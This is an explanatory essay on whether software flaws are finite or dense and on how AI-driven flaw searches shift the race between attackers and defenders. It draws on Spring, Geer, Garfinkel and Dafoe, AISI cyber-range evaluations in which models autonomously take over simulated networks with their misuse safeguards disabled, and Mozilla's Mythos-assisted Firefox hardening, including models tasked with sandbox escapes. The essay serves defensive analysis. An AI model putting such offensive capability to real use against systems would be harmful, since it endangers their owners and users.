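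It is also unclear what belongs to "the program". Spring uses "vulnerability" to mean a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate a security policy, whether written or implicit. Such conditions can come from settings, unexpected interactions between systems or changes in the surroundings, as well as from mistakes in the code. One of Spring's examples is a server that looks up internet addresses. Some organisations run such a server for everyone on the internet, and others only for their own staff. If it answers a stranger, it is working properly in the first case and has a vulnerability in the second, although the software may be identical. A company can therefore create or remove a vulnerability by changing its security policy, without changing the code.

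Hardware can also fail in ways that attackers use. Dullien lists Rowhammer, a fault in memory chips that lets an attacker flip bits in places the program was not supposed to change. Searching the program's code would not reveal this fault.

The number of states is still finite if one also counts the settings, the surrounding software and the hardware, as long as the machine and the rules stay fixed. But nobody controls all of these. A browser's maker can repair the browser, and perhaps the libraries that come with it, but not a customer's settings or memory chips.

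### A program built to have infinitely many flaws

Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos (2026), in *Vulnerability Abundance*, present what they describe as a proof that one program can have infinitely many vulnerabilities. Their program, the Vulnerability Factory, is 622 lines of C code. It has eleven functions with one classic flaw each, such as copying a message of any length into a space for 64 characters.

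The Factory also has a generator that adds new flaws each time the program runs. It reads a counter n from a file, writes the source code of a new module with five flaws in it, compiles the module so that the main program can load it, and raises the counter by one. The value of n changes the details. One of the flaws in module n is a space of 16 + n bytes that a long message can overflow, so module 7 has 23 bytes and module 42 has 58. An exploit written for one will not work on the other without changes. After k runs, the Factory has

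11 + 5k

flaws. The total passes 1,000 on the 198th run, and it passes any other limit if k is large enough.

The proof needs unlimited memory. In the C version, the counter stops at about 2.1 billion, which allows roughly 10.7 billion flaws, and most computers would probably run out of disk space sooner. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos therefore base the proof on a Turing machine, an idealised computer with an endless tape for memory. They have to change the kinds of flaw, because a message cannot naturally overflow its space on an endless tape. They rightly remark that 10.7 billion flaws would be inexhaustible in practice, but the program reaches that number by adding five deliberate flaws on every run, and nobody writes ordinary software that way.

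The proof also depends on the counting rules of the CVE catalogue, which give separate entries to flaws that sit in different components and can be fixed independently. Each module is a separate component, so each of its flaws would get its own entry. The overflows arguably all share a single cause, but Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos reply that the catalogue routinely gives OpenSSL and its offshoot LibreSSL separate entries for what is structurally the same bug. They add that the total still grows without limit even if a critic disqualifies up to four of the five kinds of flaw.

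Counting repairs at the source gives a very different result. Correcting the eleven functions and the five templates in the generator would take sixteen repairs, and no later run would produce another flaw. The modules already on the disk would still need fixing or deleting, but there are only finitely many of them at any moment. Something similar happens in real software. Browsers translate the code in web pages into machine instructions as they run, and a mistake in the translator can put a flaw into any number of translated pages. Correcting the translator removes the flaw from all of them.

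Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos write that their result does not imply that any individual piece of software has infinitely many vulnerabilities, and that it may still be possible to find and patch all of them in a well-engineered program. Their broader theorem is that all possible software, taken together, contains infinitely many vulnerabilities. That is correct, but the Factory is hardly needed to prove it, because there are infinitely many possible programs and one can put a mistake into each.

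### What the halting problem rules out

Spring argues that any modern deployed software always has more undiscovered vulnerabilities. The argument starts from the halting problem, which Alan Turing studied in 1936: write a program H that takes any program and any input, and always correctly determines whether that program would eventually stop or run for ever on that input.

No such H can exist. If it did, one could write a program C that takes the text of a program, uses H to find out whether that program stops when given its own text as input, and then does the opposite. C would run for ever if H outputs "stops", and stop if H outputs "runs for ever". When C is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H outputs about it, so H is wrong about C.

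Spring connects this with security by imagining a function that labels every state of every program as secure or vulnerable. The function would have to determine which states a program can reach, and Spring argues that this would solve the halting problem. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, gives a similar result more directly. If a property concerns what programs do rather than how their text looks, and some programs have it while others don't, then no method can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property.

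No checker can correctly decide, for every program, whether it obeys the security rule "never print the password." For any program P, we can write a program Q that runs P in a sealed-off part of memory, ignores its output, and prints a stored password if P finishes. Q breaks the rule if and only if P finishes, so a perfect checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

These theorems are about methods that must work for every program. They do not imply that every program has a flaw. A program that ignores its input and prints "hello" never prints the password, as anyone can see by reading it. Spring's step from "no general method can list the vulnerabilities" to "there are always more of them" is therefore not valid as it stands. Nearly all large programs may well have undiscovered flaws, but the halting problem cannot prove this, and it has to be established by evidence.

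The theorems also assume unlimited memory. A machine with N possible states that runs without outside input either stops within N steps or returns to an earlier state and repeats for ever, so one could in principle find out whether it stops by running it for N steps. Spring accepts that vulnerabilities are "not technically infinite" in an isolated computer with 4 gigabytes of memory, but has two replies.

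Hardly any modern program is isolated. A program with a network connection can keep reading and writing indefinitely, so Spring treats the network as an endless tape. This is reasonable if the program stores data on other machines and reads it back, because the whole system then has more memory than the local computer. But the local program still has fixed code and a finite memory, however many messages arrive, which is why Dullien models real software as a finite machine. An attacker can keep sending it new input indefinitely, but that doesn't make the number of flaws infinite.

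Spring's other reply is that a program has too many possible states for anyone ever to check them one by one. A program that can use 3.5 gigabytes of memory has about 10^8,428,839,878 possible memory contents, while a search through 10^77 possibilities is already hard enough to protect an encryption key. Even if someone could summarize each kilobyte in one true-or-false statement, about 10^1,028,912 combinations would remain.

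One argument can cover a huge number of states, so nobody has to check them one by one. Dullien's proof about the array version of the server takes about two pages, and it covers a computer whose number of possible memory contents has 631,000 digits. Spring knows that proofs can group states in this way and values them, but objects that they work best for narrow kinds of flaw and cannot show that the design was right. Dullien's server is also 45 lines long, while a browser has millions. How far such proofs can be applied to real software is an engineering question that cannot be answered from the size of the memory.

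No general method can decide whether a file in a complicated format such as PDF or HTML is valid, so Spring expects undiscovered flaws wherever programs read these formats. This is a good reason to expect flaws in PDF readers, but it does not prove that any particular reader will always have another one. Spring suggests using simpler formats, for which checking is possible.

### Finite, findable, known to be all found, or few

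Much of the disagreement comes from treating four claims as one, though each can be true while another is false. The claims are that a program's flaws are finite in number, that a search can find them, that defenders can know when they have found them all, and that there are only a few.

A fixed program on a fixed machine has a finite number of flaws, given fixed rules and a sensible way of counting. This alone is little comfort to defenders, because a finite number can still be very large, such as 10 billion.

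A mechanical search can find any flaw that violates an explicit rule after a finite number of steps, for example by printing a password. The search tries every input of one character for one step, then every input of up to two characters for two steps, and so on. If some input breaks the rule, the search will eventually reach it, even on Turing's idealised machine, so the halting problem does not make any particular flaw of this kind impossible to find. The search could take longer than the age of the universe, which is why good researchers and good AI models matter. It also cannot detect violations of a rule that nobody has specified, which was Saxe's objection.

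The halting problem does rule out a general way to know that the search is complete. If no violation has turned up so far, there may be none, or the next input may produce one. Spring gives the example of a program that survives 300 hours of fuzzing, which is little evidence of how many flaws remain. For particular programs, people can prove that certain flaws are absent or estimate from successive searches how many are left. But defenders can remove the last flaw without knowing it, and attackers would then have nothing to use.

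Theory cannot settle whether real programs contain few flaws. Geer's rough figures are that new code has 40 bugs per thousand lines, 1% of bugs are vulnerabilities, and 0.5% of vulnerabilities lead to a working exploit that somebody uses. A million lines would then contain 40,000 bugs, 400 vulnerabilities and two such exploits. The security company Veracode, which Geer also cites, finds only 0.1 vulnerabilities per thousand lines, or 100 in a million. Geer offers these figures for the sake of argument and allows that the result could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

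Records of actual attacks also suggest that most flaws go unused. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos report that by the end of 2025, the American government's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers had used held 1,484 entries, less than 0.75% of the more than 200,000 published CVEs. This is only limited reassurance. Geer reports the argument of another researcher, Dave Aitel, that the scarce resource is people who can turn vulnerabilities into exploits, and AI may remove that shortage. Attackers also need very few exploits if most people use the same software. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos point out that if four products run on 90% of machines, one exploit for each puts all those machines at risk.

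### Sparse or dense?

The number of flaws in software mattered for government policy long before AI systems could search large programs. In 2014 Americans were debating whether their intelligence agencies should keep the vulnerabilities they discovered for use against other countries or report them for repair. Schneier (2014) asked in *Should U.S. Hackers Fix Cybersecurity Holes or Exploit Them?* whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense. Each repair takes away something an enemy could have used if they are sparse, but the enemy will find another if they are dense.

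Geer (2014) argued in *Cybersecurity as Realpolitik*, a speech at the Black Hat security conference, that removing one flaw out of six is a real improvement, but removing one out of six thousand has no detectable value. He believed that flaws were scarce enough for the American government to buy up the world's supply openly and have them all fixed. HackerOne, a company that runs reward schemes for people who report flaws, notes in *The Wolves of Vuln Street* that the plan works only if flaws are scarce, and that their scarcity depends on how mature the software is.

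Simple arithmetic supports Geer's point about single repairs. Suppose that an attacker has a 1% chance of finding each flaw, independently of the others. If the program has six flaws, the attacker has a 5.9% chance of finding at least one, and removing one flaw lowers this to 4.9%. If it has 6,000, the attacker is practically certain to succeed, and removing one makes practically no difference. But even when flaws are dense, a defender can make the program much safer by removing nearly all of them. Removing 5,994 of the 6,000 lowers the attacker's chance from near certainty to 5.9%. This was impractical when each flaw took an expert weeks to find. Cheap AI searches make it practical, though a defender who stops with 100 flaws remaining still leaves the attacker a 63% chance.

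The security researcher Robert Graham rejected the choice between sparse and dense. In *vulns are sparse code is dense* (2016), a post on his blog Errata Security, he argued that flaws are sparse in a single well-studied program such as OpenSSL or the Chrome browser, so fixing them there makes a real difference. He added that the world contains so much code, changing so fast, that fixing a few bugs in assorted internet-connected gadgets hardly affects the total. As evidence of progress, Graham recalled that Windows flaws once "fell out of trees", whereas by 2016 a flaw in the iPhone was so hard to find that hackers could earn a million dollars for one.

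Some older evidence supports Graham's view. A 2006 study by Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter, which Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos summarise, covered fifteen releases of the OpenBSD operating system over seven and a half years. The rate at which people reported flaws in the original code fell significantly over that time, but not to zero, and the median flaw survived for at least 2.6 years.

Measurements of flaw density are hard to compare. One reader answered Graham's post by citing a US Air Force scan of three million lines of code, which reported one "software vulnerability" for every eight lines. That is 1,250 times the density Veracode found. The code may have been unusually bad, but the scan probably also counted every suspicious pattern, including many that no attacker could use.

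The dispute continues. Empirical Security's *The Knowing Machine* says that vulnerabilities are dense, that Spring proved it, and that AI models have now confirmed it by finding thousands of new ones in heavily audited software. Spring's argument does not prove this, for the reasons above. The AI discoveries do show that careful human review had missed many more flaws than people thought. But thousands of flaws spread over many programs fit Graham's description just as well, and their total number cannot show whether any one program is running low on flaws.

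How much patching helps depends both on how many flaws a program has and on whether attackers and defenders tend to find the same ones, as a reader of Schneier's *How Many Vulnerabilities Are there in Software?* (2015) pointed out. If they do, patching helps even when there are many flaws, because defenders remove the ones attackers would have used. If the two sides tend to find different flaws, defenders can fix most of the flaws in a program that has few and still miss those that attackers have found.

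## Who finds the remaining flaws first

Even a program with very few flaws is unsafe if attackers find them before its defenders do. AI makes both sides better at searching, so the premise that defenders find flaws no later than attackers depends on which side gains the advantage when both improve together.

### Why equal progress helps attackers first

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when attacker and defender increase their efforts in the same proportion. One of their examples is a country building a border wall. If it can afford to wall off only half the border, an invader goes round the end and the money is largely wasted. Doubling the spending closes the border and is worth far more than twice as much. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, apparently in part because of the cost, and the German army exploited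 the gap in 1940.

Their model of software makes three assumptions: the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, nobody adds new flaws, and each unit of effort finds one more flaw until none are left. If a program holds N flaws, and the attacker puts in effort A and the defender effort D, the attacker ends up on average with

min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

flaws that the defender has missed. The first factor is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the fraction the defender overlooks. If both sides find the same share p, this becomes N × p × (1 − p), the formula behind Chauvin's "empty zero-day arsenal". The table applies it to a program with 100 flaws, and adds the chance that the attacker holds at least one flaw the defender has missed, if each side finds each flaw independently with probability p.

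| Share of flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker has (average) | Chance that the attacker has at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 63% |
| 10% | 9 | 99.99% |
| 50% | 25 | Practically 100% |
| 90% | 9 | 99.99% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

An attacker often needs only one flaw, so the last column matters more than the average. The attacker's chance of getting one stays above 99% until each side finds more than 95% of the flaws. If defenders improve from finding 1% to finding 99%, and attackers improve just as much, the defenders are exactly as safe as before. The attacker's chance falls below 1% only when both sides find about 99.99%.

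The last few per cent of flaws may also take much more effort to find. Suppose each unit of effort turns up one of the 100 flaws at random, even if the searcher already knows about it. Finding half of them then takes about 69 units, and finding 99.9% takes about 687, ten times as many. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that such diminishing returns do not change the overall pattern, but they do delay the point at which defenders benefit.

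Having many attackers makes things worse for the defender in the middle of the table. If ten gangs each independently find 10% of 100 flaws, together they find about 65, and a defender who also finds 10% leaves about 59 of those unfixed. If everyone finds 99%, the extra gangs hardly matter, because the defender leaves only about one flaw to find.

Garfinkel and Dafoe call the pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling, and give four conditions that together produce it. Fully covering a point must defeat an attack there, and it must be possible to cover every point with enough investment. At lower investment, the attacker must be able to exploit gaps. Finally, an attack that fails at every point must fail altogether.

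Some physical contests meet these conditions too. A border has room for only so many troops, so Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of a ground invasion follows the same pattern as their model of software. Missile attacks on a ship probably don't meet the conditions. If the ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor works 80% of the time, then two missiles out of ten get through, and 200 out of a thousand. The ship could avoid this increase only by filling the air with interceptors, which would get in one another's way. The comparison with armour therefore depends on whether the defender can run out of places to cover, which can happen on some battlefields as well as in software.

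The result also assumes that companies invest in defence, as *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* points out. If the defender does not search for flaws, D is zero and the attacker keeps every flaw it finds. Many poorly defended organisations are in roughly this position.

### Do both sides find the same flaws?

The assumption that discoveries are unrelated is important, and researchers have tested it by measuring *rediscovery*, which is when two parties independently find the same vulnerability. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite a 2005 argument by Eric Rescorla that attackers are unlikely to have found any particular flaw that a defender finds, so looking for flaws does little to disarm them.

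Two studies from 2017 estimated how often someone else finds a flaw that one party already knows about. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, examined a private collection of about 200 zero-day exploits and estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of such flaws within a year. *Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, used more than 4,300 reported vulnerabilities, including many in Chrome and Android, and put the rate at 15% to 20% within a year. The studies looked at different kinds of flaw. People who report bugs for rewards often search the same popular programs, while a private collection consists of flaws that nobody else had reported when its owner acquired them.

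If the defender also finds a share r of the attacker's flaws, the attacker keeps N × p × (1 − r). An attacker with ten flaws would still have 9.4 after a year at RAND's rate, and 8 to 8.5 at the higher one. So when people did most of the searching, defenders removed only a small part of an attacker's stock each year. But these rates don't show that attackers and defenders look in different places, because defenders who find 6% of all flaws in a year would find about 6% of the attacker's by chance alone.

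AI may increase the overlap. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought that highly optimised tools might find more similar sets of flaws than people working in their own ways, and that this would favour defenders. Suppose that 50 of a program's 100 flaws are easy to find and 50 are hard, and that each side has a 90% chance of finding any easy flaw and a 10% chance of finding any hard one. Each side still finds half the flaws on average, but the attacker now has only 50 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 50 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 9 flaws that the defender has missed, instead of 25. The defender has found 82% of the attacker's flaws because both sides find the same flaws easy to spot.

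If the attacker and defender used the same AI model in the same way, and it always gave the same answers, they would find the same flaws. Once the defender fixed those flaws, the attacker would know of none to exploit, even if half of the program's flaws were still there.

Real models give different answers from one run to the next, and people use them in different ways. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had several models attack its own live systems, and they found previously unknown critical flaws. Results varied with the search method. Reading the source code produced the most reports of serious flaws, but an engineer who knew the code judged many of them less serious than reported, or impossible to exploit in practice. A defender who only reads code may therefore miss a flaw that an attacker finds by using the same model to probe the running system.

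### A head start or a better model

Timing matters even if both sides eventually get the same model. Attackers who run it after defenders have will mostly find flaws that are already fixed. If attackers get it first, every flaw it finds is a zero-day until defenders catch up. Anthropic gave defenders a head start in April 2026 by letting only the makers of critical software use Mythos Preview.

Such a head start probably lasts months. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) repeats an estimate that models whose weights anyone can download were four to seven months behind the best closed models at offensive cyber tasks in July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Once a model's weights are public, users can remove its safeguards and the developer cannot recall it. Defenders have those months to find the flaws, repair them and get the patches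 installed. They have less time if attackers gain access to a closed model, for example with a stolen account.

A better model can't give the attacker more usable flaws than the defender has missed. If there are N flaws, and the attacker finds a share q of them and the defender a share p, the attacker has N × q × (1 − p) that the defender has missed. If the defender finds 90 flaws out of 100, an attacker who finds half of the 100 has five that the defender missed, and an attacker who finds all of them has ten. If the defender finds 99, even a perfect attacker has only one. Navies had no such limit to rely on as guns grew bigger.

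But the limit holds only if N includes every flaw that either side can find. According to an account of the theory in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, the defender will eventually find "every vulnerability that can be discovered". Which vulnerabilities can be discovered depends on the model. Suppose an old model can find 100 of a program's flaws, and the defender has used it to repair 99. A new model can find 40 more. If the attacker gets the new model first, they have 41 flaws to use.

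AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* argues that this keeps happening. The company, which uses AI to find and fix flaws, accepts that their number is finite but holds that each better tool exposes a new set of harder ones. It notes that automated analysis is still finding flaws in the same programs after a decade of running continuously, and that brokers now pay more for exploits, up to $9 million for a chain that works on an iPhone. The continuing discoveries support AISLE's point, though some must come from new code. The prices are more ambiguous, because they would also rise if iPhone flaws were running out. AISLE also has a commercial interest in the search continuing.

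### What more machines find

The best measurements of how many more flaws the same tool finds with extra effort come from fuzzing, which is much older than language models. *Fuzzing* (Böhme and Falk, 2020) uses data from almost three hundred open-source programs and more than four years of processor time. It estimates the effect of adding machines by rescaling time, so six hours on one machine count as 45 minutes on eight. This assumes that the machines share all their findings instantly, which makes the results optimistic.

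Böhme and Falk found that a fuzzer with twice as many machines finds the same flaws in half the time, but it needs exponentially more machines to find linearly more new flaws in the same time. In one experiment, they fuzzed 25 programs, each with a known vulnerability, in eight-minute runs. They found only about four more vulnerabilities with 32 machines than with one.

This makes sense if some flaws are triggered by far rarer inputs than others. Say one input in a million triggers the first flaw, one in two million the second, one in four million the third, and so on. Doubling the number of inputs tried then reveals roughly one more flaw.

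Böhme and Falk apply their result to Google, which was fuzzing its own and other people's software on more than 25,000 machines and had found about 16,000 bugs in its Chrome browser alone. They imagine that these machines run for a month without finding anything new, and that Google then uses a hundred times as many, 2.5 million, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. An attacker with the same fuzzer would need another hundredfold increase, to 250 million machines, to find five more in a month. A hundredfold increase is about 6.6 doublings, so each doubling yields about three-quarters of a bug.

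If a defender has searched hard and fixed the flaws they found, an attacker has to search several times as much to have a good chance of finding a new one. A defender who is slow to make repairs is more exposed, because an attacker with more machines can quickly find the flaws that the defender has found but not yet fixed. If one machine takes a year to find a flaw, 365 machines can find it in about a day.

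The relationship does not by itself let defenders win for good. As long as it holds, an attacker who uses twice as many machines as the defender can expect to find three-quarters of a new bug, whether the defender used ten machines or ten million. The ratio of the two sides' spending still matters, as it did with guns and armour. Larger searches do help the defender, because many attackers could double a search that used ten machines but hardly any could double one that used 2.5 million. It also helps the defender that the relationship must eventually stop holding, since a program with a finite number of flaws cannot yield three-quarters of a new one with every doubling. Böhme and Falk studied two fuzzers, which change inputs at random and keep the promising ones. A language model that reasons about code might find rare flaws much more cheaply, or miss some altogether.

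### Is security like proof of work?

In April 2026 two bloggers disagreed about whether the results of searches for flaws with language models also depend mainly on spending. Technology writer Drew Breunig's *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (2026) compared these searches with the puzzles that secure Bitcoin and some other cryptocurrencies.

In Bitcoin, computers compete to add the next batch of transactions to a shared record. Each runs guesses through a hash function, which turns any input into a string of bits that looks random. The first to find an input whose output begins with enough zeros wins, and that input is its *proof of work*. If the rules require 40 zeros, each guess has a 1 in 2^40 chance, so finding a winner takes about a trillion guesses on average. Nobody knows a better method than guessing, and there is practically always another winning input to find. The chance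 of winning therefore depends only on how many guesses a computer makes, and one that guesses twice as fast as another wins twice as often.

Breunig argued that if a model keeps finding exploits as long as somebody pays for more tokens (the units of text it reads and writes), defenders must spend more tokens finding exploits than attackers will. He expected that programmers, after writing and reviewing their code, would add a hardening stage in which a model looks for exploits until the budget runs out. He thought this favoured widely used open-source software because the many companies that depend on it can share the cost of the search, though he recognised that attackers will also spend more on attacking it.

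Breunig says the race can end because the market value of an exploit determines how much a defender must spend. Suppose an exploit for some program is worth $100,000 to an attacker. The defender then has to search only until finding the next flaw would cost more than $100,000. Flaws may remain, but profit-seeking attackers have no reason to look for them. But a government that wants a particular person's messages may well pay more.

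Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the Redis database and blogs as antirez, replied that proof of work is the wrong analogy. Enough guesses are sure to solve a hash puzzle. Repeated runs of a model on the same code take different paths at first, but the number of meaningful paths is limited. The search eventually reaches *saturation*, the point at which searching the same program by the same method finds almost nothing new. Sanfilippo argued that the model's intelligence then becomes the limit, so the winners will be those with better models and earlier access to them.

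His example is an old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It lies in the code for selective acknowledgements (SACK), the messages by which one computer tells another which pieces of a transmission have arrived. To see the bug, a model has to combine three facts:

1. The code does not check where the reported range starts. This looks harmless, because the start must come before the end, and the code does check the end.
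2. A sufficiently extreme number causes an integer overflow, meaning that it no longer fits in the space for it, and the comparison between start and end gives the wrong answer.
3. The program can then enter a branch of the code that relies on an item of data that isn't there.

Sanfilippo reports that weak models often flag the missing check or the overflow without working out how the two combine. Somewhat stronger models are less likely to report a bug, because they produce fewer false reports but still cannot follow the whole chain. Mythos Preview could follow it. A test that checks only whether a model points at the right line would therefore credit weak models for lucky guesses. Sanfilippo tried this himself and invites readers to repeat it with a cheap open model, but he doesn't say how many runs he did, and he describes only one bug.

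His claim that a weaker model would never find the bug, even with infinite tokens, is also too strong if taken literally. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so it would eventually write the right explanation by luck. An attacker could recognise it by testing whether the resulting exploit works. In practice, this matters only if the attacker can run enough attempts to get that lucky.

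The same calculation applies to both positions. If a single run of a model has probability s of finding a particular flaw, then k runs all miss it with probability (1 − s)^k.

- If s is 1%, a defender misses the flaw with a probability of 37% after 100 runs and 0.004% after 1,000. After that, even a million runs give an attacker practically no advantage.
- If s is one in a million, a defender's 1,000 runs will almost certainly miss the flaw, and an attacker's million runs have a 63% chance of finding it.
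- If s is practically zero, nobody finds the flaw with this model, however much they spend.

Breunig is right about flaws that are very hard but not impossible for the best available model to find, and Sanfilippo is right about the rest. They disagree about how many flaws lie in that middle range. Breunig allowed for this by making his conclusion depend on models not reaching diminishing returns. Even if Sanfilippo is right, the quantity of resources may still matter, because building a better model usually takes a great deal of computation and money.

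### The test behind the argument

Breunig relied on a test in which AISI had models attack a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that human experts would need 20 hours to complete it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the goal as stealing sensitive data from a protected internal database. On the way, the model has to steal credentials, move from machine to machine and work out how unfamiliar programs function.

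AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, each with a limit of 100 million tokens. It was the first model to complete the attack, and it averaged 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Models were still making progress as they approached the token limit, and AISI expected them to do better with more tokens.

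Breunig puts the price at $12,500 per attempt, or $125,000 for all ten. That works out at $125 per million tokens, Anthropic's price at the time for text the model writes. Text it reads cost a fifth as much, so the real bill was probably much lower.

This is evidence that more tokens help a model attack a network, but only weak evidence that finding flaws is like proof of work. AISI built The Last Ones with a weak route for models to find, so there was always something to discover. The rising curve shows how far a model gets along one chain of attack. It doesn't show how many new flaws a model would find after defenders repaired the earlier ones, because nobody repaired anything between attempts. The test also had no active defenders, and models were not penalised for actions that would have set off an alarm. Models may do better with more tokens simply because they have more time to recover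 from dead ends.

The later results fit Sanfilippo's emphasis on ability better. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With ten attempts each, that difference could be luck. But the newer version of Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a second simulated network, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

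On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a harder network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took it over in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The successful attempts also cost much less than one would expect from Breunig's figure. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, against $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra.

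Zero Energy comes closer to a search for unknown flaws, because its builders did not know of a way in. The models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier networks. But the network did not change between attempts, and a set-up mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was responding, that the network had no cloud systems or real users, and that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. The test therefore does not prove that extra spending could never have made up for the weaker model.

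A test on real products is more informative about unknown flaws. The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to give models goals such as running their own code on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware, with no planted flaws. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra met 86 of the 226 goals and GPT-5.6 Sol met 34. Some goals could be met with known flaws, but GPT-6 Astra also found several zero-days (previously unknown flaws) that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, including one in a widely used database system. GPT-6 Astra's successful attempts cost substantially less than GPT-5.6 Sol's at the same price per token. Neither model met any of the hardest goals.

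OpenAI found a similar difference when it gave the two models 20 recently published flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages. GPT-6 Astra turned them into working attacks far more often, used far fewer tokens, and also discovered two zero-days. This supports the view that a better model can help more than a bigger budget. It doesn't show whether the weaker model had reached saturation or would have found the same flaws with a hundred times as many runs. To find out, someone would have to run one model on a real program until it stopped finding flaws, fix all the flaws it had found, and then compare the results of a much longer search by the same model with those of a search by a better model.

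## What AI searches of Firefox, curl and Linux found in 2026

Something fairly close to that experiment happened with three programs in 2026. People repeatedly searched the Firefox browser, the file-transfer program curl and the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) with increasingly capable AI models, and developers fixed much of what the searches found. If one of these programs was running out of flaws, later searches should have found fewer than earlier ones.

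### What running low would look like

Dan Geer gives a simple way to estimate how many flaws a program held at the start. It needs two equally good searches, with developers removing everything the first one finds before the second begins. If each search finds any given flaw with probability p, the first finds on average n1 = N × p flaws, and the second finds n2 = (N − n1) × p. Dividing n2 by n1 gives 1 − p, and from this it follows that

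N = n1² / (n1 − n2)

If the first search finds 80 flaws and the second finds 60, then p is 25% and N is 6,400 / 20, or 320. The two searches have removed 140 of these, so 180 remain.

Chance can change the estimate considerably. With 240 flaws left and p at 25%, a second search would typically find 53 to 67, giving an estimate of N between 237 and 492. The formula is also unreliable if the second searcher is better than the first. In the same program, a second searcher with a 30% chance of finding each flaw would find 72, and the estimate would be 800. If that chance were 50%, the searcher would find 120, and the estimate would be minus 160.

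When some flaws are harder to find than others, the formula makes the opposite error and underestimates the total. Suppose a program has 100 easy flaws and 900 hard ones, and each search has an 80% chance of finding any given easy flaw and a 1% chance of finding any given hard one. The first search finds about 89 flaws and the second about 25 more. The formula then estimates a total of 124, although the program started with 1,000.

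Better searching can also hide depletion completely. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and nobody adds more. Searchers find 1% of the remaining flaws in the first month, 2% in the second, then 4%, 8%, 16% and 32% as they improve. Their monthly finds are 10, 20, 39, 75, 137 and 230 flaws. The count rises every month, even though more than half the flaws are gone by the end.

Researchers were looking for signs of depletion long before AI could search code. Rescorla (2005) used a public database to check whether people reported fewer flaws in a program as it aged, and found little sign that they did. The data were too rough to distinguish a slow decline from a constant rate of discovery. Ozment and Schechter (2006) did find a decline in OpenBSD. They traced each flaw to the version that introduced it, which let them separate the original code from later additions. This matters because a count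 that mixes the two can stay level even while the original code is getting safer. About 62% of the flaws reported during their study were already there when it began, and 61% of the lines in the final version had not changed since then.

### Firefox

In 2025, Mozilla typically fixed 20 to 30 security bugs in Firefox a month. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, the number rose to 60 to 70 in February and March 2026, and to 423 in April. An early search with Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 bugs. Of April's 423, Mythos Preview found the 271 that Holley announced, and outsiders reported 41. Mozilla found the other 111 itself, roughly a third with Mythos Preview, a third with other models and a third with older techniques such as fuzzing.

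Mozilla had tried language models on its code before, including GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, but they raised too many false alarms. The newer system lets a model test possible bugs by running code. Mozilla starts many temporary virtual machines and gives the model on each one a file to search. Mozilla in effect tells the model that this part of the code contains a bug and instructs it to find the bug and write a test case. The model runs the test case and drops the possible bug if nothing goes wrong. Mozilla then removes duplicates, and its engineers assess and repair what is left. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort.

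Reproducible test cases are strong evidence that the bugs are real, but weaker evidence that attackers could use them. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs high, 80 moderate and 11 low. It rates a bug high when it causes symptoms such as the program using memory it has already released. Mozilla assumes that somebody could exploit such a bug with enough effort, and generally doesn't build exploits to check. Many of the bugs were sandbox escapes. To look for these, the model may alter Firefox's code inside the sandboxed process to imitate an attacker who has already taken over that process.

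Several of the bugs were very old. One had been present for 15 years in the code that handles captions on web forms, and another had been present for 20 years in a little-used formatting language. A table with more than 65,535 rows was enough to trigger a third, because it overflowed a 16-bit number. Fuzzers had missed that bug for years.

In Mozilla's logs from 2026, the models also tried many times to escape the sandbox by a method that Mozilla had already blocked, and failed. Objects in JavaScript, the language of web pages, inherit behaviour from shared templates called prototypes. In earlier years, researchers had escaped the sandbox by tampering with prototypes that Firefox's privileged code relied on. Mozilla then froze these prototypes by default instead of fixing each case. The models' failure supports the premise that a good repair also stops stronger attackers, at least for the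 models of that spring.

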